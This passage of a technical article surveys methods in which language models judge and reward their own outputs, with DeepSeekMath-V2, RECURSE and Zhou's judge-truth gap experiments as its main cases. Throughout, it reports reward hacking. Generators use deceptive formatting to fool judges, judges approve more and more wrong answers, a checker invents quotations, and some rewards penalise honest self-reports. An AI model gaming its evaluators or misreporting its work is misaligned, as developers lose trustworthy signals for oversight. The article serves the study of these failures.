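The idea relies on the observation that recognising a fault is often easier than avoiding it. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some searching, but checking it takes two quick calculations. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, call this difference the generator-verifier gap. Shao and colleagues similarly argue that since people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, a model might learn to do the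 same. They add that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. If a reviewer claims that line seven divides by zero, for example, the checker knows where to look.

A weak checker can also catch more faults by reading each proof many times. If one reading of a flawed proof finds the fault with probability q, and readings are independent, then n readings all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.2, a single reading misses the fault 80% of the time, but 16 readings all miss it less than 3% of the time. A developer can therefore run the checker 16 times on each new proof, use the combined result as a label, and train a new checker to reach the same verdict in one reading.

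The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the checker shares the generator's misconception, q is zero and the checker will miss the fault even in a thousand readings. Bootstrapping can make a checker do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which is consistent with the limit on how much a closed loop can learn. Experiments are needed to show how far that takes a model on hard tasks.

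### Models that reward themselves

Yuan and colleagues built an early version in 2024 with Meta's Llama 2 70B. They started with 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. To make the judging examples, they had the model explain and score answers that people had already ranked, then kept the outputs that agreed with the human ranking. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

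The model improved as a judge as well as a writer, but about four fifths of its improvement in judging came from the trusted human rankings it started with. It agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs of answers before training on those judging examples and 78.7% afterwards. Two rounds of training on its own verdicts then raised agreement to 81.7%.

The model's answers improved more. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds. The average answer also became more than twice as long, and evaluators tend to favour long answers. The model improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggested to the researchers that training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off eventually.

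*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to delay that by training the judge too. A single model, based on Llama 3 8B, answers prompts and judges each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the same model acts as a meta-judge and compares its judgements in pairs. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst judgements. The researchers compared this method with ordinary self-rewarding, using the same measures against long answers in both. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

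| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With a meta-judge | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding had almost stopped improving by round 4, while the version with a meta-judge gained another four points. On a harder set of prompts, the final scores were closer, at 27.3% and 29.1%, and their margins of error overlapped.

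It is less clear that the judge got much better. On 170 pairs of answers, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the self-rewarding judge and 56.0% for the original Llama model. The meta-judge also became more biased towards high scores, preferring the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and reported that the meta-judge's biases had hindered further progress in the third.

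People had ranked answers for the judge to learn from, but nobody had graded judgements for the meta-judge. Without trusted examples of its own, this extra level of checking did not help for long.

### Self-assigned rewards for puzzles and integrals

Simonds and colleagues tested self-judging on tasks where a program could also check the answers, so they could see when the judge was wrong. In a later version of their paper, they call the method RLSR, for reinforcement learning from self reward. The generator was Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge was a frozen copy of it. The judge received the question and the final answer, without the generator's explanation, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

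The researchers tried four versions of the judge's instructions on Countdown. With three of them, the generator learned to make the judge accept wrong answers by using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. With the most explicit version, the generator improved by about 20% over the baseline, as much as one trained on rewards from an exact checker.

That result is encouraging, but it depended partly on the exact checker. The researchers had refined the instructions so that the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and they needed the checker to know which answers were wrong. On a task without an exact checker, a developer would have had four plausible sets of instructions and no easy way to tell that three of them would fail.

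For integrals, the model practised on 9,000 machine-generated variants of problems from the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, and judged its own solutions. Its score on the exam rose to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%. The researchers describe the rise as an 8% improvement. The score then levelled off, which they thought was probably because the judge never improved.

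In another run, GPT-4o judged a different generator, which started at 50%, already above GPT-4o's own score, and rose to 67%. This is good evidence for the generator-verifier gap, because GPT-4o's judgments trained a model to score far higher than GPT-4o itself. However, the exam has only 20 questions, and the training problems were variants of exam questions, so the results may not extend to integration in general.

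### Using reference solutions only to make the training data

A trusted start can also consist of solved problems. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SCRIT, a method that shows the critic correct solutions while it writes its training examples, then removes those solutions. On its own, the model, Qwen2.5-72B, tended to approve wrong solutions step by step. It found more of the errors when it could compare a solution with a correct one.

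Each critique ends with a corrected solution. The model checks this correction without the reference, and the method discards the critique if the model finds any error. The model then learns to write the surviving critiques from the problem and the flawed solution alone. About 342,000 of 665,000 critiques survived, including 92% of those for the school-level problems of GSM8K but only 27% of those for olympiad problems. The filter therefore removed a larger share of the training data where good critiques would have been most useful.

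After training, the model could correct 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. On the model's own solutions, the result rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. This smaller gain matters more for bootstrapping, because a model that trained on its own verdicts would be judging its own solutions. On tests that also required the critic to locate the first error, an accuracy score (F1) averaged over five datasets rose from 37.8% to 45.0%.

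The filter, like the rewards for better revisions, checks the correction but not the fault named in the critique, so a critique that identifies the wrong step as the error can still pass.

### A verifier and a meta-verifier for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues described in November 2025, is the most developed example of bootstrapping. It differs from Meta-Rewarding in that experts supplied trusted examples at both levels of checking.

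The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers used these scores to train the first verifier, but it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score, even if it invented the flaw it described. Mathematicians then graded the verifier's reviews on the same scale, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades.

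The meta-verifier follows written rules. If every fault named in a review is invented, the review gets 0. If some are real and some invented, it gets 0.5. If all are real, or the review names none, it gets 1, unless the wording is inaccurate or the score does not match the faults, in which case it gets 0.5. The verifier's new reward is

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the review has the required layout and 0 otherwise, R_score is the original reward for matching the expert's score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a correct score can no longer make up for a wholly invented criticism.

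The proof from the earlier example shows the difference. Its true score is 0.5 because it omits the case n = 1. The results in the table hold if the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly.

| Fault named in the review | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The real one: the case n = 1 is missing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.52 |
| An invented one: a division by zero | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.18 |
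| The real one: the case n = 1 is missing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.17 |

The review that invents a fault used to get the same reward as the one that reports the real fault, and now it gets none. But the last review, which misses the real fault and approves the work, gets a higher reward than the third, which finds the fault but exaggerates its importance. In this group, training makes the mistaken approval slightly more likely.

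The meta-verifier examines only the faults that a review names. Under its instructions, it must accept a review that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. It therefore protects against false critiques but not missed faults. The expert's score has to guard against missed faults by lowering R_score when the verifier approves a bad proof.

After this training, the average grade of the verifier's reviews on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that assigned those grades had also supplied the reward. The grades would rise if the verifier had stopped inventing faults, but also if it had learned which invented faults the meta-verifier fails to catch. Expert grades for the new reviews would have distinguished these explanations.

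### Rewarding the generator for admitting mistakes

The generator's basic reward is the verifier's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the generator to write a proof and review it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-review part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

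R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-review. It is calculated by multiplying a measure of how closely the generator's own score matches the verifier's by a meta-verification grade for the faults listed in the self-review.

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the generator's total reward is 0 if it claims success and 0.24 if it admits the failure and names a real fault. If the verifier scores the proof 0.5, the total is 0.62 with an accurate self-review and 0.50 with a claim of perfection. The full reward of 1 requires a proof that the verifier accepts and a self-review that agrees. The reward therefore encourages the generator to look for faults and fix them before it finishes.

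The generator earns this reward by agreeing with the verifier, which may be wrong. Suppose the verifier misses a subtle flaw in a proof and scores it 1. The generator receives 0.76 if it reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0, but 1 if it describes the proof as perfect. Training therefore penalizes the generator for honestly reporting a flaw that only it detected.

### Replacing the experts' labels

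As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. At first, the researchers ran the verifier several times on each proof to point out possible faults to the human graders. They then automated the rest of the work:

1. The verifier writes n independent reviews of a proof.
2. For each review that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The review counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
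3. The procedure looks at the reviews that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no review has found a valid fault, the proof receives a label of 1. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. Five reviews find no problems, one gives the proof 0.5 and two give it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both reviews that gave 0, the label is 0. If it confirms only one of them, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the dataset. If it rejects all three critical reviews, the label is 1.

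The procedure rejects most invented faults, at least if the meta-verifier's errors are independent. If each assessment is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. An invented fault passes about 6% of the time, and two both pass about 0.3% of the time. But if the meta-verifier tends to misjudge a particular invented fault, all five assessments may confirm it.

Missed flaws are a bigger problem. A label of 1 means that the verifier made n attempts and found no flaw that held up under checking. If the verifier cannot recognise a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data as a correct one. A later verifier that finds the flaw and correctly scores the proof 0 will then earn an R_score of 0. The reward for these proofs is therefore circular, and it trains later verifiers to miss the same flaws.

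In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that checks showed good agreement with experts, but they do not give the rate of agreement. They also do not report n, m and k, or the number of proofs that the experts scored, so we cannot tell how small the trusted start was.

The system started with expert scores for proofs, expert grades for reviews, the developers' rules for both, and a capable base model. Without that model, a few labels would have achieved little. By the end, nobody was checking the new labels individually. The models also no longer had separate origins, because each round's generator began as a copy of that round's verifier, and the next verifier began from a model that combined the skills of both.

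### How well the proofs held up

The best evidence that the training worked is the grades mathematicians gave the final system's competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

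These scores required a lot of computing. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then used the reviews to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64. On the others, the generator usually identified the real faults in its own work. So in this small set, the verifier's confidence was a good guide to whether the mathematicians would accept a proof.

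Some of the other results depend on the verifier alone. Shao and colleagues used their own verifier to judge which proofs were correct when they compared their model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems. They also used it to score the tests in which the generator improved its proofs by revising them repeatedly. A generator that had learned to exploit the verifier would also score well on these tests.

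The competition results make severe exploitation unlikely, since expert graders would have caught proofs full of hidden errors. But the results reflect the combined effect of the training data, the verifier, the meta-verifier and the large search. The researchers did not train a comparable generator without the meta-verifier, so it is unknown how much the meta-verifier contributed.

### Whether criticism gets easier at each level

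The automatic labelling relies on the assumption that judging a criticism is easier than making one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger assumption that the task keeps getting easier as people judge criticisms of criticisms. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions in five subjects, with 64 questions in each. Some answered directly. Others read two answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer of their own. Others read two of these critiques along with the original answers and did the same.

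Accuracy rose at each level in all five subjects. In mathematics, it went from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. A third level of critique, which the researchers tried in two subjects, raised mathematics to 93.8% and English reading from 60.9% to 67.2%. People also became more confident and usually took less time.

Someone at a higher level sees more people's work, however, and could do better for that reason alone. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote that used the same total effort. This leaves a much smaller benefit for the second level of criticism:

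| Subject | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

A critique of critiques scored four points higher than a vote among critiques in mathematics, the same in Chinese reading, and between 0.1 and 2.6 points higher elsewhere. One question out of 64 is worth about 1.6 points, so most of these gains amount to a question or two, and the experiment supports the assumption only weakly.

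The researchers then had people judge the work of models that were better at the task than the people were. On difficult mathematics questions, people answering alone were right 43.8% of the time. After reading two answers from the larger of two Qwen models, they were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the model itself. Also reading the model's critiques raised this to 70.3%, but adding a third level lowered it to 65.6%. The third level also lowered accuracy in two of the other three combinations of model and subject. When models wrote the critiques, the first level or two helped people, but the third usually did not.

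Models working without people did worse. On most of the tests, their critiques were no more accurate than their first answers. On questions it had answered correctly only some of the time, Qwen2.5 14B chose correctly 55.5% of the time when it saw one right answer and one wrong one. When both answers were wrong, it gave the right answer 1.1% of the time, and another level of criticism raised that to 1.6%.

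These models had no special training in criticism, and they had to answer the question, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier only has to decide whether a named fault exists. The results therefore do not refute Shao and colleagues' narrower claim. But they suggest that a model that can answer questions cannot necessarily judge criticism, and that adding more levels will not help a model whose starting material is all wrong.

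### Removing the labels from the reward

DeepSeek used expert labels in the reward for the early rounds. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that uses no expert labels, even at the start. It trains a judge to decide whether an answer meets each item on a written rubric, such as "the reply asks for the missing information". A copy of the judge, updated after every training step, then checks the judge's reasoning and gives it a score from 0 to 4, which is the only reward used in training.

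In the first design, the judge answered YES or NO to each rubric item, and the checker answered YES or NO about each of the judge's decisions. Both used the same weights, so training that made the judge answer YES more often did the same to the checker, which raised the reward. Over 90 training steps, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.0%. After the researchers had the checker give a single number from 0 to 4 instead, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. They claim to have removed only this shortcut.

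Even the improved version got worse if training continued for too long. Liu and colleagues therefore used 100 prompts with human-verified labels to decide when to stop. They calculate an index, V, from the judge's accuracy A and the checker's average error e, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3.

The checker's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between the scores of two reviews, and each score can be wrong. The table covers the main model, Qwen3.5-9B. The values of V come from putting the reported figures into the formula.

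| Measure | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts, difficult items | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error, on its 0–4 scale | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| V | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Judge's accuracy on the same prompts, all items | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Agreement with doctors on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

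Between steps 130 and 200, the judge kept improving on the items the researchers were monitoring and got worse at almost everything else. A developer who watched only its accuracy on those items would have stopped training much too late. The checker's error gave an earlier warning. In the late stages, the checker gave high scores to mediocre reasoning and sometimes made up quotations to justify the scores. This is the reverse of a false critique, because it defends reasoning that deserved criticism.

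The decline was milder in the other two models. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, lost a little accuracy on most tests after the recommended stopping point but kept improving on one.

Liu and colleagues argue that the judge and checker need to improve together, and some of their comparisons support this. With a frozen checker, accuracy on the difficult items reached only 62.7%. When the model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own verdicts, accuracy reached 65.3% and then fell to 56.5%. But a fixed checker with 27 billion parameters led to 73.1% on the same items, nearly as high as with the updated copy. It did worse than the copy on medical answers but better on summaries and on choosing between two responses. A larger checker from outside the loop therefore remains a serious alternative.

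Human labels still influenced the result because the researchers used them to decide when to stop training. They saved 20 versions of the main model, so choosing one could bring in at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information from the labels. This is very little, which suggests that a small trusted set can be useful even when it is never part of the reward. But the model also had other outside help, since it trained on rubrics from an existing collection and on answers from 16 different models, some of them much stronger.

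### What later recipes kept

Later work on proofs has kept the trained verifier but changed where the trusted labels come from. *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses a large set of human-audited labels and rewards the verifier only for correctly judging whether a proof is right or wrong. A separate language model judges whether the verifier's writing is fluent.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model writes each proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean's formal language, and Lean's results provide a label for each step of the ordinary version. Training on these labels raised a small verifier's accuracy at labelling steps from 48.2% to 74.7% on 200 held-out proofs. The same model reached 60.3% after training on PRM800K, a large set of step labels from people. The labels also improve as models get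 better at writing proofs, so this version of bootstrapping can grow without the verifier labelling its own training data.

The closest successor to DeepSeekMath-V2 is an Nvidia system that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They trained two specialised versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. One learned by imitation from about 415,000 examples, including 236,360 reviews of proofs and 52,016 meta-verifications. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro model wrote the initial proof attempts for these. The other version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that largely followed DeepSeek's design. However, the researchers cut the weight on self-review from 0.24 to 0, so the generator was rewarded only for its proof.

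At the 2026 IMO, the system accepted a proof during its search only if all 16 reviews, eight from each specialised model, gave it full marks. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

The official grading also showed where the model judges had erred. During the contest, the system's own verifier estimated a total of about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues later had a separate jury of models grade the proofs, and its total was about the same. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for problems 3 and 6, the two that the system failed to solve. The researchers describe this as a shared blind spot of model-based verification, and repeated reviews cannot remove this kind of error.

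## The case that the loop needs evidence from outside

The model judges that gave too much credit to Nvidia's two failed IMO proofs agreed with one another, and only the official graders caught the mistake. Supporters of outside evidence expect such shared mistakes to keep going unnoticed in any loop made entirely of models. They base this on a theorem about information and on experiments in which researchers checked a self-judging model's answers without showing the judge the results.

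### What a closed loop cannot learn

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) sets out the theorem's consequences for training. As before, X is what the model should learn, P is its weights, and P′ is its weights after training on data it wrote itself. The loop is closed if everything that goes into P′ comes from P and random noise.

The proof splits the information that P and P′ jointly contain about X in two different ways:

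I(X; P, P′) = I(X; P) + I(X; P′ | P) = I(X; P′) + I(X; P | P′).

The term I(X; P′ | P) is what the new weights would add for someone who already knew the old ones. In a closed loop it is zero, because noise contains nothing about X. Rearranging gives

I(X; P′) = I(X; P) − I(X; P | P′).

The last term is the information that training has lost. It is never negative, so the new weights contain no more information about X than the old ones did.

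Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, so that knowing the right one is worth one bit. A model that favours the right answer 80% of the time has about 0.28 bits. If it writes its favoured answer 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, a new model that learns only from this text will be right 74% of the time and have about 0.17 bits. More samples would reduce this loss of information, but no number of them would take the new model above 0.28 bits.

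An outside signal S changes the limit to

I(X; P′) ≤ I(X; P) + I(X; S | P).

The added term is the information S gives about X beyond what the weights already contain. In the example, a test that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the model's, would add at most 0.36 bits. A judge that repeats the model's own assessment adds nothing, however confident it is.

Li and colleagues also count a frozen judge as an outside signal, because it does not change as the model trains. This is only partly right, because a frozen copy of the starting model can restore knowledge lost in later rounds but cannot add new knowledge.

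In their own work, the researchers used a model to infer from a conversation what a user wanted and then judge whether a response met those requirements. They repeatedly trained this judge on its own earlier verdicts, without outside evidence. It accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected almost all of them, although the responses had not changed. Its criticisms looked reasonable in every round. The researchers give no figures for this, but it shows that a circular reward can produce false critiques as well as undeserved approval.

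### What computation can add

The theorem concerns how much information a model contains, but a model often fails to use all of it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot create information but argue that it can make "hidden knowledge" easier to reach. Finding a model's most probable response to a prompt can take an enormous search, whereas calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Training can do the search once and store the result in the weights, which they call sharpening.

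In the simplest version, the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and a penalty of strength β keeps the trained model close to that starting model. The trained model that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), where p is the original probability. With β = 0.5, this means cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. If a model's three possible responses start at 50%, 30% and 20%, they end up at about 78%, 17% and 5%.

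If the 50% response is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 78% without outside help, but if the 30% response is correct, it falls from 30% to 17%. Sharpening helps on questions where the model's most probable response is right and hurts on the others, so its overall effect depends on which kind is more common. It also depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage: the starting model must give good responses enough probability for training to find them.

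Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that the theorem assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence of a set of rules at once. For such an observer, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since it started with only the rules of the game and a simple learning algorithm, yet in practice it reached superhuman play. The objection is sound, but AlphaZero is a weak precedent for self-judging, because the rules of the game determined the winner and the program could not change them.

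Two other papers describe self-training on language in similar terms. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on text the models had written without any prompt, and concluded that the models improved by amplifying what they already knew. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has a model write its own problems and solutions. It lists the same restriction among its limitations and adds that consistent errors still enter the training data.

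The amplification can also run out. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* followed a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds as it wrote its own problems and was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Its accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it no longer found some solutions it had found before. Performance also rose, plateaued and declined with five other self-training methods. After an improved self-training method that stopped before the decline, further training on selected outside problems raised the average score across seven mathematics tests by 2.1 points.

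Improvement from within therefore has a ceiling, and the reward gives no warning when the model reaches it.

### A check that the judge never sees

Zhou measured how far a self-judging model's verdicts can drift from the truth. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the school-level word problems of GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then judged each one from the question, the final answer and a short explanation, without a reference answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected.

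Zhou kept a check outside the loop. A program compared the final answer to each of 1,319 test problems with the known answer, and neither the judge nor the training used the result. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so there was little room to dispute which were right.

Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on the hidden check went from 21% to 20%. These are averages over three runs. In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

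The difference between the two measures, the judge-truth gap, follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Write EM for the share of answers that exactly match the reference, FPR for the false-positive rate, and FNR for the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate of 1 − FNR and wrong ones at a rate of FPR, so its pass rate is

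EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR.

Subtracting EM gives

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR.

Before training, the false positive rate (FPR) was 0.651 and the false negative rate (FNR) was 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Zhou reports the detailed rates for only one run. In that run, training raised the FPR to 0.906 and left the FNR almost the same, so the gap grew to about 0.72. The gap after training averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

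FPR is at most 1 and FNR is at least 0, so the pass rate cannot exceed 100% and the gap cannot exceed 1 − EM. The experiments show how close training brings a judge to this limit, and that accuracy before training is a fair guide to the risk.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 4B model, little reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
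| GSM8K, 8B model, little reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Harder GSM8K variants, 4B model, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA, 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. The gap there was slightly negative because the judge's wrongful rejections outnumbered its wrongful approvals.

The filtering formula shows how the rise in FPR affects training data. Before training, 20.9% of answers were correct, and the judge accepted 96.4% of the correct ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so about 28% of accepted answers were correct. After training, 20.2% of answers were correct, and the judge accepted 96.5% of the correct ones and 90.6% of the wrong ones, so the correct share of accepted answers fell to about 21%. Keeping only the accepted answers would therefore have raised the correct share by seven percentage points before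 training, but by only one point afterwards. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which drives learning, shrank to less than a fifth of its original size.

A control run suggests that the reward was responsible. Zhou kept the data and algorithm the same but rewarded exact matches with the reference instead of the judge's approval. The judge's pass rate barely moved, and accuracy rose by three points. That rise is small, so even a perfect reward would not have taught this model much in such a short run.

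The effect is also less consistent than it appears in the main figures. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

### Other judges make the same mistakes

A natural response is to use a different judge. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges that were not involved in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

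| Judge | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Although the generator had trained only against its own judge, all the other judges accepted its wrong answers more often. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, so the judges were not simply rewarding length.

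Requiring three judges from different developers to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. If the three had erred independently, about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92) would still have passed, and correlation between their errors accounts for the rest. The Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only about two percentage points.

Zhou explains the correlation by assuming that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. For example, if half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the others, then each judge accepts half of all wrong answers. Three independent judges would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three would all accept about 36%, because they tend to err on the same ones. If training teaches the generator to write only plausible errors, that share rises to 73%. No voting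 rule can fix this if an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer, because plausible errors make every judge more likely to accept.

Using the three judges together as the training reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern with a different algorithm, GRPO, and generators that wrote ordinary worked solutions. Across 12 pairings of generators and judges on GSM8K, no generator's average accuracy rose by more than four points at any stage, while the judges' approval rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it. One answer that a judge accepted was to a problem about three people who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step was right except the total, which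 the generator gave as 31 instead of 41.

Wang's control runs again based rewards on known answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator gained 5.4 points in these runs, so the judges caused its lack of progress when they supplied the rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter generator showed no clear gain even with known answers, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

Stronger judges did less damage. With the smaller generator, judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers, respectively. The generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with the smallest judge and stayed at 33% with the largest, so the largest judge prevented harm but did not improve the generator.

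A judge can also become stronger by reasoning at length before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reasoned with judges that did not. Generators trained with reasoning judges scored much higher by the standard of a larger model, but they too had learned to exploit their judges. The two kinds of judge had performed similarly on a fixed test set after fine-tuning, so a judge's test accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would work as a reward during training.

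### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems when working alone, but it approved most of the wrong answers it read. Zhou's explanation is that reading a finished answer biases the judge towards it.

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the generator's answer when unsure, helped only a little. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the generator's answer only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the generator's answer the whole time. Hiding that answer worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

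The improvement arises because a judge that commits to its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, here about 7%. The 71.9% rate under the earlier instruction was about ten times this limit, which suggests that the judge had not been working independently.

If 20% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 97% of correct answers and 1.2% of wrong ones, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 21% under the original judge. Zhou also used the method as a training reward, with the generator's answer hidden. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The method stopped reward hacking, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

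Much of the effect's size comes from the experiment's design. Zhou restricted the generator's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The judge therefore solved 93% of problems and the generator about 20%, although both started from the same weights. When the generator could reason fully, it was right about 84% of the time, and ordinary judging overrated it by only 9 points. A developer who trains a model at the edge of its ability does not have this gap between judge and generator.

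In Zhou's tests on computer code, answering first did not help a judge that also struggled with the problems. Each judge picked the best of 16 programs for each problem, and unit tests provided the hidden check. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

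Having the judge answer first also adds no evidence from outside the loop. It makes better use of what the weights contain, the kind of gain Huang and colleagues describe, but it fails when the generator and judge share a misconception. In the coin problem, a judge that also adds the probabilities will commit to 100% and accept the generator's answer of 100%.

Finally, the method needs answers that can match exactly, and two good essays on the same question will share few sentences. A judge of critiques could list the faults it sees before reading the critic's list, but deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same fault takes another judgement. A real fault the judge had missed would also look invented.

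### A collapse that a few known answers prevented

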